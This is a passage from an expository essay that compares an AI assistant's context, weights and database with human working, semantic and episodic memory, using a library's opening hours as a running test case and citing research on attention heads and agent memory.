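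Even that division may not be clean. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) ranked attention heads by their importance for tasks that use the context and, separately, for tasks that use the weights. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top 2 per cent of heads for the two kinds of task did not overlap. Among the top 20 per cent, 22 per cent of the heads were on both lists, about what would be expected by chance. The most important heads may therefore be specialised while many others are not. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that heads favouring the context and heads favouring the weights can switch roles when the conflict between the two sources changes slightly. The library's testers could check for this switching by giving one assistant a different closing time in each store, varying how strongly the stores disagree, and repeating the lesion each time.

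Of these stores, the context is most often proposed as the match for human working memory, and like working memory it holds what the system is currently using. But H.M. lost a number as soon as his attention moved elsewhere. The testers could check for the same loss by mentioning the closing time, giving the assistant a long and demanding task, and then asking for the time. If the assistant can still answer whenever the sentence remains in its context, the context is more like a page it can reread. Capacity also differs. A person can hold six or seven digits, while Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Meets Brain* that the largest context windows hold millions of words or parts of words, although models tend to neglect what is in the middle.

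To test facts stored in the weights, the testers could adapt the synonym test that showed E.P.'s learning was inflexible. They could train the assistant on one sentence about the reading room, then ask on which day it closes at 6.40, or whether a visitor who arrives at 6.45 on a Thursday can still use it. If the assistant could only repeat the sentence, its learning would resemble E.P.'s, but if it could answer the new questions, it would be more reasonable to call the fact semantic memory. The result might depend on how many different sentences the testers used in training, in which case no single human label would fit everything in the weights.

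An AI assistant's database could hold general facts, such as the closing time, and events, such as a visitor's complaint last Tuesday. One could call the facts semantic and the events episodic. But if the assistant uses the same search for both, turning it off removes access to both, whereas the early hippocampal damage that Vargha-Khadem studied impaired memory for events and largely spared factual knowledge. Most agents blend kinds of memory, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), and designers have no reliable rule for when a series of recorded events should become a general fact.

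The difference between the three stores is clearest when the library changes its hours. Staff can correct the database immediately for all later conversations. A correction in the context lasts only for that conversation. The weights keep the old hours until someone retrains the model, which Liang and colleagues describe as expensive and liable to damage other things it has learned. Anyone who has to correct or erase a fact therefore needs to distinguish all three stores. Someone predicting how damage would affect the model may need to distinguish only two ways of using them, and neither division requires the names of human memory systems.
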